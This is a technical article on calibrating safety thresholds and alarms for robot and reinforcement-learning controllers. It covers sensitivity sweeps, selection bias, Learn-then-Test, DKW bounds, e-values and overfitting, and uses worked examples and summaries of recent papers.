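| Coverage target | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.1% | 9.1% |
| 40% | 12.7% | 9.4% |
| 60% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| 80% | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The lowest and highest collision rates differ by six rollouts, 27 against 33. The standard error of each rate is about 1.6 points, so these results are compatible with the target having no effect, or with a fall of a few points in the collision rate. *CoSMO* also claims to dominate a version calibrated offline at every target. It had fewer collisions at every target, by as few as three rollouts, but the offline version had more successes at 20% and 40%.

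Running more seeds solves this problem where simulation takes little compute. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 500 seeds to test different limits on the probability that a rollout's total cost is too high. The achieved rates settled at a quarter to a half of the limits, so the limits alone would make the controller look riskier than it is. The method relies on Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the tail of any distribution using only its mean and variance, and so usually overstates the probability of a high cost.

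*OmniPiano* (2026), a set of simulated piano-playing tasks for robot hands, varies a limit on the total cost per rollout from 4.32 to 144, with three seeds per limit. Neither of its two learning algorithms met the strictest limit after five million training steps. For one algorithm, the two stricter limits reduced reward and playing accuracy. For the other, the loosest limit gave the lowest accuracy, though with only three seeds this may be due to chance.

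A sweep can also look stable because the threshold never matters. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) compares robot-control models and checks whether their safety ranking survives changes in the definition of a violation, such as the largest permitted contact force. In 33 of 90 moderate changes, no model's result changed, because the robots never came near the threshold. The benchmark therefore also reports ranking stability for the remaining cases alone, which is good practice for controllers too. A threshold can also be so strict that no method performs well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied one cost limit of 20 to six simulated tasks. In two of them, the reward of all four methods fell to nearly zero, so the methods could not be compared.

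Unlike these sweeps, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) shows what a different calibration set would have done. Its filter refuses any action whose risk score is at or above a threshold. The threshold is a quantile of the scores of 598 known hazards, one from each calibration rollout. For a 2% target, the threshold is the 11th smallest score, so that the filter accepts at most 2% of hazards on average. Over seven calibration levels, the mean share of safe actions that one version of the filter refused ranged from 28% down to 4.4%.

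Across 200 draws of the calibration data, the share of safe actions refused at the 2% target ranged from 26% at the 10th percentile to 34% at the 90th. If the hazards are independent, the true rate of accepted hazards should vary across draws with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The share of safe actions refused varies much more because many safe actions have scores close to those of the least obvious hazards, which makes the ratio g/f large.

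### What to put in a sensitivity report

For a controller with a calibrated threshold, a useful report would contain:

- violations and performance for every setting, both with their units, and the achieved violation rate next to the target
- at least four or five targets, spaced by ratio (10%, 5%, 2%, 1%) because thresholds change most at the strict end
- the share of steps or rollouts in which the threshold changed the controller's action, so that readers can recognise a threshold that never matters
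- several training seeds, with the spread between them separate from the spread between test rollouts
- thresholds recomputed from resampled calibration sets, with results for a low, a middle and a high one
- confidence intervals for the differences between settings, since those are what the reader wants to know.

To resample, the engineer draws 100 rollouts from the log of 100, with repeats allowed, recomputes the threshold, and does this a thousand times on a computer. This takes little work because only a few of the resulting thresholds need new runs of the controller. The method can't produce a score larger than the largest in the log, so it understates the uncertainty of very strict thresholds. A second independent log is worth collecting for those thresholds.

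The test rollouts require the most resources. Each threshold setting needs about 770 rollouts for a difference between violation rates of 5% and 3% to reach two standard errors. Starting every setting from the same initial states usually reduces this number, because difficult starts then affect all settings alike. For a physical robot, the engineer can run the full sweep in simulation, test two or three thresholds on the hardware, and report the wide confidence intervals that result from so few hardware runs.

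## Choosing the tolerance on validation rollouts

An engineer who picks the best of several settings on validation rollouts will probably underestimate the chosen setting's violation rate, possibly by a large margin, because that setting may have performed best partly by luck.

### Twenty settings with the same violation rate

Suppose an engineer compares 20 settings of the braking car, and all of them truly lead to a violation in 5% of rollouts. She tests each on 50 independent validation rollouts. A given setting has no violations with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, so

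probability that at least one of the 20 has none = 1 − (1 − 0.077)²⁰ = 80%

So she will usually pick a setting with a measured rate of zero. The lowest of the 20 measured rates averages 0.4%, less than a tenth of the true rate.

A confidence limit computed only for the selected setting doesn't correct for choosing it from several on the same rollouts. For one setting chosen in advance, 59 rollouts without a violation are enough to claim a violation rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence. But if 20 settings have true rates just above 5% and each gets 59 rollouts, at least one will have no violations about 63% of the time, and the engineer will then wrongly claim that its rate is at most 5%.

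The bias is smaller if all settings run from the same starting states, because their results then rise and fall together. It is also small if one setting is much safer than the rest and is chosen for that reason rather than by chance. The bias is largest when there are many similar settings with few rollouts each.

Engineers often tune several numbers together, which multiplies the number of settings they compare. Tomashevskiy's method for changing traffic has four such numbers: the quantile level q, the recovery tolerance η, the forecast horizon and the tightening strength λ. Five values of each make 625 combinations. If every combination has a true violation rate of 5% and gets 100 independent rollouts, there is a 98% chance that at least one shows no violations. Settings that the engineer tried and dropped earlier also count, since she would have kept them if they had looked good.

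### A fresh test for the winner

The simplest remedy is to retest the selected setting on rollouts that were not used to select it. This tests only one setting, so an ordinary confidence limit is valid. The number of new rollouts needed is the same whether the engineer compared 20 settings or 625.

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, build this step into a learning algorithm. A chance-constrained MDP (Markov decision process) is a reinforcement-learning problem with a limit on the probability that a rollout's total cost is too high. In one of their experiments, training produces 250,000 successive versions of a policy, and the algorithm draws one at random as its candidate. It then runs the candidate on

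M = 2 ln(2m/ζ)/ρ²

new rollouts for each of the m safety limits, where 1 − ζ is the confidence level and ρ is a safety margin. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded measurements is likely to be from its true mean. With M rollouts, it puts each measured violation rate within ρ/2 of the true one. The algorithm accepts the candidate if every measured rate plus ρ/2 is within its limit, and otherwise returns "unresolved".

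The m in the formula comes from a union bound. Lu and Yi divide ζ equally among the safety limits, much as Lindemann and colleagues divide α among time steps. Lu and Yi do not need to divide ζ among the 250,000 versions of the policy as well, because the algorithm validates only one.

The experiment had a single limit of 13%, a ρ of 0.35 percentage points and 95% confidence, which required 602,267 rollouts under Hoeffding's inequality. The measured rate was 12.62%. Adding 0.175 points gave 12.79%, so the candidate passed. Hoeffding's inequality requires more rollouts than necessary here because it allows for the large random variation of a rate near 50%. An exact binomial bound would have needed fewer than 100,000 for the same allowance.

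A good controller can easily fail a test on a small set of rollouts. With 59 rollouts and a 5% target, the engineer can't accept any violations, and a controller with a true violation rate of 1% passes only 55% of the time. With 200 rollouts she can accept up to four violations, and the same controller passes 95% of the time.

If the winner fails, testing the runner-up on the same test rollouts raises the chance that a bad controller passes. The engineer should either collect new rollouts for the second test or plan for two tests from the start, each with an error probability of 2.5%.

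Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization*, calculate how much the allowance for error must grow when a validation set is reused many times. Their language-model agent fixes software bugs and proposes changes to its own memory notes. It keeps a change only if its success rate on the same 50 validation tasks rises by at least two percentage points. Later proposals can depend on earlier decisions, so the error bound must cover every sequence of decisions that could have led to an accepted change. With their variance estimate, 100 decisions and 95% confidence, the bound still allows the first accepted change to lower the true success rate by 12 points. They therefore measure the final gain on 100 separate tasks, where the allowance for error is 4.8 points.

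The reused tasks still worked well as a filter. The agent's success rate fell by an average of 6.1 points between its peak and the end of the run without them, and by 1.5 points with them. A reused validation set can therefore be good for choosing between settings even when it gives a poor estimate of how well the chosen setting performs.

### One allowance for every threshold

Sometimes the candidates are all thresholds on one fixed score, such as the car's largest forecast error in each rollout. For any threshold, the engineer can count the share of calibration scores above it. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality states that, with confidence 1 − δ, the true share is no higher than the measured share plus

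√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

for all thresholds at once. This is the same allowance as in Vovk's simpler formula, which covers one threshold chosen in advance. For 100 rollouts and 95% confidence it is 12.2 percentage points. The engineer can look at the whole curve, pick any threshold for any reason, and add 12.2 points to its measured rate.

This allowance is large compared with a strict target. With 100 rollouts, even a threshold above every score only guarantees a violation rate of at most 12.2%. A 5% guarantee requires at least 600 rollouts, compared with 59 if the target is fixed in advance. With 1,000 rollouts the allowance is 3.9 percentage points, so a 5% guarantee permits at most 11 scores above the threshold, compared with 38 if the target is fixed in advance.

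Like Hoeffding's inequality, the DKW inequality is too conservative for strict targets because it adds the same allowance at every target level. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses the DKW inequality to let the engineer choose α after seeing the data, and gives a formula for how conservative the result is. With the paper's slightly wider allowance and a permitted failure probability of 5%, the guarantee for a 5% target fails for less than one in 100 million calibration sets.

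*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a version that adjusts the allowance to the estimated variability at each level. Because this version also accounts for the strong correlation between errors at neighbouring levels, it needs a smaller correction than treating each level as a separate test. Its guarantee is approximate and improves as the calibration set grows.

An engineer who can name a few possible targets in advance doesn't need either method. If she lists 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%, she can split the usual 5% error probability equally among them, giving each 1.25%. With 1,000 rollouts, the 5% target then permits 34 scores above the threshold, close to the 38 permitted if it were the only target.

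### Learn-then-Test

The DKW inequality doesn't help when the settings differ in their forecast horizon or fallback, because each setting then has its own scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a method that works for any list of settings. For each setting, the engineer starts from the hypothesis that it is too risky, meaning that its true violation rate is above α. She certifies the setting only if the data make this hypothesis implausible. The measure of plausibility is a p-value. For x violations in n rollouts it is

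p = probability of at most x violations in n rollouts if the true rate is α

A small p-value means that so few violations would be unlikely for a setting that is too risky.

Testing many settings requires a correction such as Bonferroni, which certifies a setting only if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of settings. With a 5% target violation level and 95% confidence, certifying a setting that shows no violations takes 59 rollouts if it is the only one tested, 117 if there are 20 settings, and 184 if there are 625. The number per setting grows slowly, but testing all 625 settings takes 115,000 rollouts in total.

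Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The engineer puts the settings in order before looking at the calibration results, usually from the most cautious to the least. She tests each one at the full level δ and stops at the first that she can't certify. Suppose she tests five margins for the braking car on 200 rollouts each, with α and δ both 5%:

| Margin | Rollouts with a violation | p-value | Result |
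|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 0 | 0.00004 | Certified |
| 1.6 m | 2 | 0.002 | Certified |
| 1.2 m | 4 | 0.026 | Certified |
| 0.8 m | 6 | 0.124 | Not certified, stop |
| 0.4 m | 4 | 0.026 | Not tested |

She can use any of the three certified margins, and will probably choose 1.2 m because it causes the least braking. She can't use the 0.4 m margin, even though it had as few violations as the 1.2 m margin. The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.01, so she could certify only the two largest margins.

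No correction is needed because the engineer can't make a mistake without certifying the first setting in the sequence that is truly too risky, and the probability of certifying it is at most δ. All the earlier settings are safe enough, and the engineer reaches the later ones only after certifying this one. The argument still works if all the settings share the same rollouts, or if a smaller margin turns out to be safer than a larger one. The guarantee holds for any order, but a bad order can make the method useless, since the engineer certifies nothing if the first setting fails.

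Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points in the sequence and divide δ among them. This helps when the safest setting could be somewhere in the middle.

The choice of p-value matters a great deal. One based on Hoeffding's inequality also works for graded costs, such as the severity of a collision, and has the formula

p = exp(−2n(α − measured rate)²)

when the measured rate is below α. For four violations in 200 rollouts it gives 0.70 instead of 0.026. Even for no violations it gives 0.37, so the engineer could not certify any of the five margins. For violations that either happen or don't, she should use the exact binomial p-value, as Hulsman does.

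To set a threshold on a single fixed score with fixed-sequence testing, the engineer starts above the largest logged score and works downwards. With 100 rollouts, a 5% target and 95% confidence, she stops at the second-largest score, which is also what the quantile rule gives for the calibration set in hand. Searching through the thresholds therefore doesn't make the result more conservative if α is fixed. The DKW inequality is more conservative because it also leaves the choice of α open.

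Combinations of q, η, horizon and tightening strength have no obvious order for testing. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest learning an order from a separate part of the data. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, describe a related method called Pareto testing, which keeps only the settings that no other setting beats on both safety and performance, and tests these in sequence. The engineer could use half of her rollouts to reduce 625 combinations to perhaps ten, and the other half to certify settings from those ten.

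### Certifying a selection of training data

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) applies Learn-then-Test to simulated robots that learn only from logged rollouts. Some of these rollouts are unsafe, meaning that their total cost is over a budget. The method scores each rollout by how safe it looks, selects those that score at or above a threshold, and trains a policy to imitate them. It learns the score from pairs of short clips in which a labeller has marked the safer one. In the experiments, these labels come from the simulator's cost function, not from people.

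To choose the threshold, Haroon and Fleming draw 200 rollouts at random from the pool and label each one as safe or unsafe. Then they use fixed-sequence testing:

1. Start with the 15% of the pool that has the highest scores.
2. Count the unsafe rollouts among the labelled ones in this selection, and test the hypothesis that more than 25% of the whole selection is unsafe.
3. If the p-value is at most 10%, certify the selection and repeat the test with a lower threshold, down to one that keeps 70% of the pool.
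4. Stop at the first failure and use the last selection that passed.

The p-value comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which replaces the binomial when the sample is drawn without replacement from a finite pool. About 30 of the 200 labelled rollouts fall in the first selection, which passes if at most about four of them are unsafe.

If even the first selection fails, the method uses the same 200 labels to compute a Clopper–Pearson lower confidence limit on the share of safe rollouts in the pool. It then selects that share of the pool from the top of the ranking and reports the selection as uncertified.

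The method certified a selection on four of 15 tasks. The trained policies kept their average cost within the budget on 12 of the 15, including eight where the selection came from the fallback. The certificate is therefore a strict test, and its absence is only weak evidence of whether the policy will stay within budget. Imitating only the truly safe rollouts also succeeded on 12 tasks, but that requires a label for every rollout in the pool.

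The method certifies the composition of the selected training data, not the policy trained on it, as Haroon and Fleming stress. On the simulated swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected rollouts were unsafe, well below the 25% limit, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Staying within budget on average is also a weak standard. Haroon and Fleming tested the trained policies separately and estimate that, over all 15 tasks together, 22.4% of individual rollouts went over budget, compared with 62.7% for policies that imitate the whole pool.

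The 10% error probability is easy to misread too. It limits how often the method issues a false certificate among all possible draws of the 200 labelled rollouts, including draws that lead to no certificate. Haroon and Fleming checked this with 2,000 new draws for each combination of task, training seed and sample size, and the highest rate of false certificates was 7.8%. But someone who is holding a certificate wants to know the probability that this one is false, which can be as high as

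δ / probability of getting a certificate

For a task on which 66% of draws produce a certificate, this is 15%. On the task with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, fewer than 1% of draws produced a certificate, and all of those were false. Haroon and Fleming therefore estimate the probability of a certificate from the 200 labels and report it with the result. Other users of Learn-then-Test should do the same, because a certificate for a setting that rarely passes is weak evidence.

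### Choosing α after seeing the trade-off curve

Learn-then-Test lets the engineer choose freely among the certified settings, but she has to fix α and δ beforehand. Engineers often look at the curve of violations against performance and then pick a target that keeps performance acceptable. A guarantee for an α fixed in advance doesn't cover a target chosen this way.

Suppose that 5% of the car's rollouts truly have an overestimate above 1.20 m, and the engineer finds any margin larger than 1.20 m too restrictive. She counts the number x of scores above 1.20 m in a log of 100 rollouts and reports (x + 1)/101, the lowest target for which the quantile rule allows a 1.20 m margin. A log with unusually few large errors makes the margin look safer than it is. The reported target is below the true 5% in 44% of logs and below 2% in about 4% of logs.

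In Haroon and Fleming's sweep, a 5% limit certified nothing and a 10% limit almost nothing, and they call 25% the practical operating point. If the sweep influenced that choice, the stated error probability for the original 15 tasks doesn't account for it. They avoid this problem on five further tasks, which they tested with all settings frozen.

Engineers need to see the curve before choosing a target, because someone who fixes 1% blindly may end up with a car that never leaves a junction, or may miss that 0.5% would have barely reduced performance. The easiest solution is to choose the target α on one set of rollouts and compute the threshold on another. With 200 rollouts, the engineer can draw the curve from the first 100, choose α, and compute the threshold from the other 100. The usual guarantee then holds in full, because she chose α before looking at the second set. If she used all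 200 for both steps and relied on the DKW inequality, the allowance for sampling error would be 8.7 percentage points, and she couldn't guarantee a 5% violation level with any threshold.

E-values are another way to leave α open. An e-value is a number that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Such a number can reach 20 at most 5% of the time, so a value of 1/α or more counts as evidence against the hypothesis at level α. Here, the hypothesis is that the new rollout is exchangeable with the logged ones. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that, with e-values, α may depend on the calibration data in any way and still satisfy

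average of (true error rate / reported α) ≤ 1

This guarantee is weaker than the usual one, since the error rate can be well above the reported α in some cases if it is below α in others. The engineer with the 1.20 m margin already satisfies it. Her reported target is too low in 44% of logs, but the ratio averages 0.994. Her calculation is a simple e-value method that counts the scores above one fixed threshold. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) develops the same idea for classification. It fixes the size of the prediction set first, then determines α from the data and estimates the resulting error rate from the calibration set.

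For an engineer who hasn't fixed the margin, e-values can be very conservative. One standard e-value divides the new score by the average of all n + 1 scores, including the new one. Solving for the score at which it reaches 1/α gives

margin = (sum of the logged scores) / ((n + 1)α − 1)

The ten scores from the first section add up to 6.05 m, which gives a margin of 5.04 m for a 20% target, compared with 1.20 m from the quantile rule. Other e-values may give a smaller margin, but this guarantee requires an e-value. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) cites a proof by Koning that every p-value with this property is the inverse of an e-value.

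For most controllers, it is better to use separate rollouts for the curve and the threshold, because this gives a stronger guarantee with a much smaller margin. E-values are more attractive when there are too few rollouts to split, or when several people will choose different targets from the same log.

None of these methods determines whether a target is acceptable. If engineers always relax α until their controller can meet it, the limit no longer protects anyone. They can avoid this by fixing the highest tolerable violation rate before the sweep, based on the harm a violation would do, and using the curve only to decide whether to be stricter. If the margin is applied to a fixed score, this needs no statistical correction. Any margin larger than one that guarantees at most 5% exceedances also guarantees it, so engineers can choose a larger one from the same curve as long as they still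 claim only 5%.

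## Thresholds fitted to the rollouts used for training

Computing the threshold from the training rollouts avoids setting aside data that could have improved the controller, but the resulting margin is usually too small, because training reduces the model's errors on those same rollouts. In the extreme case, the braking car's network reproduces every clearance in its training rollouts exactly. All its logged errors are then zero, so every quantile of them is zero and the car gets no margin. On new roads, the network will overestimate the clearance at some step of nearly every rollout.

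Linear regression gives a formula for the shrinkage. Suppose an engineer fits a model with p adjustable parameters to n measurements, the noise is normally distributed with variance σ², and every measurement has the same influence on the fit. Then

variance of the errors on the training data = σ²(1 − p/n)

variance of the errors on new measurements at the same inputs = σ²(1 + p/n)

If she sets a margin that only 5% of the training errors exceed, more than 5% of new errors will exceed it:

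| Parameters per measurement (p/n) | New errors above the margin |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 100% | 50% |

The engineer can't use this formula to correct the margin for a neural network. Many networks have more parameters than training examples and still predict new cases well, so the parameter count doesn't show how much smaller the errors are on the training rollouts than on new ones. She has to measure the errors on rollouts not used for training.

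### One cut-off on a fixed score

Choosing a threshold also means fitting to data, but only a single number. If the score is fixed and the logged scores come from rollouts not used for training, the quantile rule corrects for this fitting by moving up at most one place in the sorted list of scores.

The overfitting is small because a cut-off only divides the sorted list at one point. But training a network with enough parameters can lower the score of each training rollout separately. If the engineer then sets the cut-off on those same rollouts, moving it up one place in the list doesn't help, because every score is too low.

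In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much a cut-off on a fixed score overfits. They trained simulated robots with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which one network, the critic, estimates the future reward of each action. With very large networks and four training updates per step, these estimates can grow out of control. A guard stops the training run when the critic's error gets too large, but by then the run has wasted tens of thousands of steps.

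Bu and colleagues score a run by how fast the logarithm of the critic's estimates rises between steps 5,000 and 15,000. At step 15,000, the program aborts the run if the score is above a threshold. A correct abort saves the steps the run would still have used before the guard stopped it. They count a wrong abort as losing a full run of 80,000 steps.

| | Walker2d (two legs) | Ant (four legs) |
|---|---|---|
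| Training runs | 64 | 32 |
| Runs stopped by the guard | 31 | 11 |
| Precision (share of aborts that were correct) | 79% | 91% |
| Recall (share of failing runs aborted) | 71% | 91% |
| Steps saved, threshold fitted to other runs | 444,109 | 247,386 |
| Steps saved, threshold fitted to the same runs | 524,109 | 327,386 |
| Steps saved, threshold from the other robot | −688,153 | 93,990 |

The precision, the recall and the first row of savings come from cross-validation. Bu and colleagues split the runs into eight groups and tested each group with a threshold fitted to the other seven. Compared with fitting and testing on the same runs, this reduces the saving by exactly 80,000 steps for both robots, the equivalent of one extra wrong abort. The best threshold for all 64 Walker2d runs equals the score of one run that should continue. When that run is held out, the fit probably gives a slightly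 lower threshold, which then wrongly aborts the run.

Using one robot's threshold on another did far more damage than overfitting. The Ant threshold is about 19% lower than Walker2d's, and it aborted 57 of the 64 Walker2d runs. Lowering the Walker2d threshold by even 5% turns the saving into a loss of 152,449 steps, which implies at least nine more wrong aborts. Evidently, many runs that should continue have scores just below the threshold.

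### Thresholds from eight to 56 runs

Bu and colleagues also fitted the Walker2d threshold to random subsets of the 64 runs and tested it on the rest, with 500 draws for each subset size:

| Runs used for the threshold | Runs left for testing | Median steps saved per test run | Range (5th to 95th percentile) | Draws that saved nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 2,531 | −13,329 to 7,518 | 34% |
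| 16 | 48 | 3,116 | −7,770 to 8,504 | 23% |
| 32 | 32 | 4,901 | −4,971 to 11,204 | 19% |
| 48 | 16 | 5,982 | −8,620 to 17,253 | 24% |
| 56 | 8 | 7,702 | −14,443 to 24,523 | 29% |

The median saving triples as the number of runs used to fit the threshold rises from eight to 56. The share of draws without a saving rises again at the bottom of the table, but this isn't evidence of worse thresholds, because with only eight test runs a single wrong abort lowers the saving by 10,000 steps per run and the results vary more. Collecting the 64 labelled runs took about 4.5 million steps. At the median saving of 7,702 steps per run, the threshold needs 584 further runs with the same robot and settings to save that many.

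The score itself may also be slightly overfitted. Bu and colleagues chose its time window using the first 32 Walker2d runs. In those runs, a failing run had a higher score than a surviving one in 87.5% of pairs, compared with 72.3% in the next 32 runs and 74.9% in 28 later ones. The confidence intervals are wide enough that chance could explain the difference. With the threshold fixed in advance, the program saved 130,085 steps over 21 new runs, about a quarter of what perfect foresight would have saved.

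These thresholds are used to save computing time, not to protect people or machines. The program missed nine of the 31 failing Walker2d runs and still counts as a success because the steps saved elsewhere made up for them. Saved steps could not make up for collisions. Bu and colleagues also warn that the benefit holds only for the settings they calibrated, and no Ant run earned a positive reward, so the savings on Ant have little practical value.

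### A hundred thousand steps from a hundred rollouts

A log of 100 rollouts with 1,000 steps each contains 100,000 errors, but they carry much less information than 100,000 independent ones. If the car's forecast is too high at one step, it is probably too high at the next. For the share of steps above a threshold, the equivalent number of independent steps is roughly

effective sample = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

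where n is the number of rollouts, m the number of steps in each, and ρ the average correlation between exceedances at two steps of the same rollout. With ρ = 0.01, the 100,000 steps are worth about 9,100 independent ones. With ρ = 0.1 they are worth 991, and with ρ = 0.5 only 200. Longer rollouts hardly help, because the effective sample can never exceed n/ρ.

Averaging over overlapping windows makes the scores more dependent on each other. If each score is the mean of the last ten errors, neighbouring scores share nine of them. Even if the errors were independent, 1,000 such scores would carry only about as much information as 100 independent ones. The problem is worse in Tomashevskiy's recovery measurements, where neighbouring windows can share almost all of their 1,000 steps.

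Repeated random seeds can make a sample look larger than it is. A seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, and the same seed on the same machine often gives the same rollout. When Bu and colleagues ran 21 training runs twice, the pairs that the program didn't abort matched at every logged record. Suppose the 200 rollouts in the car's log are really 100 rollouts, each recorded twice. For a 5% target, the engineer takes the 196th smallest score and believes she has 97% confidence. That score is the 98th smallest of 100 distinct scores, so her true confidence is 88%.

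Using one score per rollout, as in the braking car's rule, removes the dependence between steps. An engineer who resamples the log to estimate how much the threshold varies must also draw whole rollouts, because drawing single steps would make the threshold look far more stable than it is.

### Rollouts from a policy that no longer exists

A reinforcement-learning program changes its policy throughout training, so early rollouts may look nothing like those of the finished controller. Many programs keep old steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. The buffer used by Bu and colleagues holds a million steps, and all their runs are shorter than that, so it still contains every step since the start of the run, including 5,000 from before any learning.

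A threshold computed from such a log reflects a mixture of policies. Suppose half of the car's logged rollouts come from an early policy that drove slowly and had an overestimate above 1.20 m in 2% of rollouts. The other half come from the finished policy, which drives faster and has an overestimate that large in 8% of rollouts. The rate across the whole log is 5%, so an engineer targeting 5% chooses a margin of about 1.20 m, but the finished policy exceeds it in 8% of rollouts. If the early policy had instead driven wildly into unfamiliar situations, the margin would probably be too large. Adding more rollouts in the same proportions doesn't correct either error.

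The safest remedy is to freeze the policy and log new rollouts with it. In principle, the engineer can instead reweight the old rollouts by how much more likely the finished policy is to produce them, but these weights quickly become extreme. If the finished policy is 1% more likely than the old policy to take the logged action at each of 1,000 steps, the rollout gets a weight of about 21,000, and a few rollouts then determine the threshold.

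Holding data out doesn't solve this problem, as *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues, September 2026) illustrates. The method starts from a Decision Transformer, a network that learns from logged rollouts to choose actions based on the recent history of states, actions and rewards. During operation, the network's own actions produce that history, which can drift away from anything in the logs.

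In their method, the network can use a history of 1, 5, 10 or 20 steps. For each history, the method averages the errors of the last ten predictions of the next state and rejects the history if the average is above a threshold. A critic then chooses the highest-value action from those based on the remaining histories. If all four are rejected, the network uses the shortest. The threshold is the quantile at α = 5% of the same ten-step averages in held-out rollouts, so it is not affected by errors being smaller on training data.

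In the held-out rollouts, about 5% of the averages are above the threshold by construction. The rate was much higher when the network controlled a simulated ball in a maze:

| How the network chose its history | Steps above the threshold | Score (100 = expert) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 steps | 30.1% | 56.3 |
| One step after an alarm, otherwise 20 | 11.5% | 58.2 |
| Highest value, no threshold | 28.7% | 60.1 |
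| Threshold first, then highest value | 8.6% | 68.6 |

On nine simulated walking and running tasks, the rate with the full history was between 9.8% and 25.1%, and with the new method between 4.6% and 8.9%. Part of this fall is automatic, because the method selects histories with low recent errors and the measurement uses the same errors. The higher score is better evidence that the threshold helps, although it comes from only three trained networks, each tested on 100 episodes. (The main results give 66.1 instead of 68.6 for the same task.)

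Gautam and colleagues disclaim any formal guarantee because the ten-step windows overlap, later states depend on the network's own earlier actions, and a different policy produced the held-out rollouts. They treat the threshold as an empirical scale and judge it by its effect on performance. On two mazes, performance was stable for α between 1% and 10% but fell at 20%.

### When failures are too rare to hold out

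Holding out data to set the threshold is a problem when the score has to be learned from failures and there are few of them. With 25 recorded failures, an engineer might use 15 to learn the score and 10 to set the threshold. The score then loses 40% of its examples, and the lowest target that ten failures can support is 1/11, or 9.1% of failures missed. If all 25 could be used for both, the lowest possible target would be 1/26, or 3.8%.

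The alarm by Feldman and colleagues, which compares a robot's state with states in which a person stopped it, achieves this. Its basic score is the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded failure. Every recorded failure is at distance zero from itself, so a threshold fitted directly to these scores would overfit. It would be zero, and the alarm would go off only for exact repeats. Feldman and colleagues therefore measure the distance from each failure to the nearest *other* failure and apply the quantile rule to these distances.

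Suppose a robot has failed at 1, 2, 4 and 7 m along a corridor. The distances from each failure to the nearest other one are 1, 1, 2 and 3 m. For a target of at most 20% missed failures, the threshold is the fourth-smallest distance (⌈5 × 0.8⌉ = 4), which is 3 m. The robot therefore gives an alert within 3 m of any recorded failure.

This is valid because a fifth failure from the same distribution would be treated like the other four. If we compute the distance from each of the five to its nearest neighbour, the new failure has at most a one in five chance of being more isolated than all the others. The engineer had to set the threshold without the new failure, but adding a point can shorten the old failures' distances to their nearest neighbours, never lengthen them. If the new failure is at 5 m, for example, the distances for the failures at 4 and 7 m fall from 2 and 3 m to 1 and 2 m. Her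 threshold is therefore at least as large as one computed from all five failures, and a larger threshold gives more alerts.

With N failures and a target ε, the alarm flags on average at least a fraction 1 − ε of new failures, provided that ε is at least 1/(N + 1). If no two distances between states are equal, this average is also at most 1 − ε + 2/(N + 1), so the rule isn't very conservative. Each unsafe rollout contributes only one failure state, which keeps the failures independent.

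This guarantee holds on average over sets of failures. Feldman and colleagues cite the beta distribution to explain why coverage varies less when there are more failures, but that distribution applies only if the score is fixed in advance, and here the failures define the score. Their proof therefore doesn't show how well the threshold from any one set will work.

A second version of the score subtracts the squared distance to the nearest safe state from the squared distance to the nearest failure. It gives fewer false alarms, and the guarantee still holds because the safe states don't enter the quantile. For camera images, a network can compress each image into a shorter list of numbers, but the engineer mustn't train it on the recorded failures, because it could learn to place them close together, which would again make the threshold too small.

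### Quadcopter results

In the simulated drone flights with 25 recorded crashes and ε = 20%, ending the flight at an alert reduced collisions from 52% to 4% (two of 50 test flights). Over 20 repetitions with 500 test flights each, the share of flights that failed without an alert stayed within the guaranteed limit.

Feldman and colleagues compared their alarm with three standard types of classifier, holding out 10 of the 25 failures to set the classifiers' thresholds. At equal miss rates, their alarm had fewer false alarms than all of them except a random forest that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe data, which did about as well. The methods differed in both the type of classifier and how they used the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from not holding failures out.

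Another test of the alarm used a controller that relies on camera images to fly through a gate. A person watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 of them. Each of 20 random splits used 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights to set up the alarm and the rest to test it. Across these splits, the average miss rate stayed below the target with all four ways of compressing the images. The number of false alarms varied a lot and was highest for a network trained on the small set of safe flights.

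They also let the alarm trigger a fallback that steers towards a recorded safe flight. With ε = 10%, collisions in simulation fell from 52% to 6%. They then flew a real quadcopter 30 times with a target of roughly 5% unsafe flights. It avoided the behaviour the person had objected to, such as flying through a ladder. These flights can't confirm that the target was met, because they covered only six combinations of start and goal, and even if none was unsafe, the upper confidence limit on the rate of unsafe flights would be 9.5%.

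### Leave-one-out and cross-validation

The same idea works less well for a neural network, because removing one rollout from its training data can change its other errors in either direction. An engineer with 100 rollouts can still train 100 networks, each on a different set of 99, and measure each network's error on the rollout left out of its training. She then trains a final network on all 100 rollouts and uses the quantile of the 100 errors as its margin. This often works well, but it has no general guarantee, because the final network wasn't tested itself and may behave differently from the others if training is unstable.

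A variant called the jackknife+ keeps all 100 networks. At each step, every network makes a forecast and subtracts its own error on the rollout it didn't train on, and the car uses a low-ranking value among the 100 results. If the rollouts are exchangeable, the average violation rate is at most 2α, twice the bound for a separate calibration set. In practice it is usually close to α. Running 100 networks at every step may be too slow for a car.

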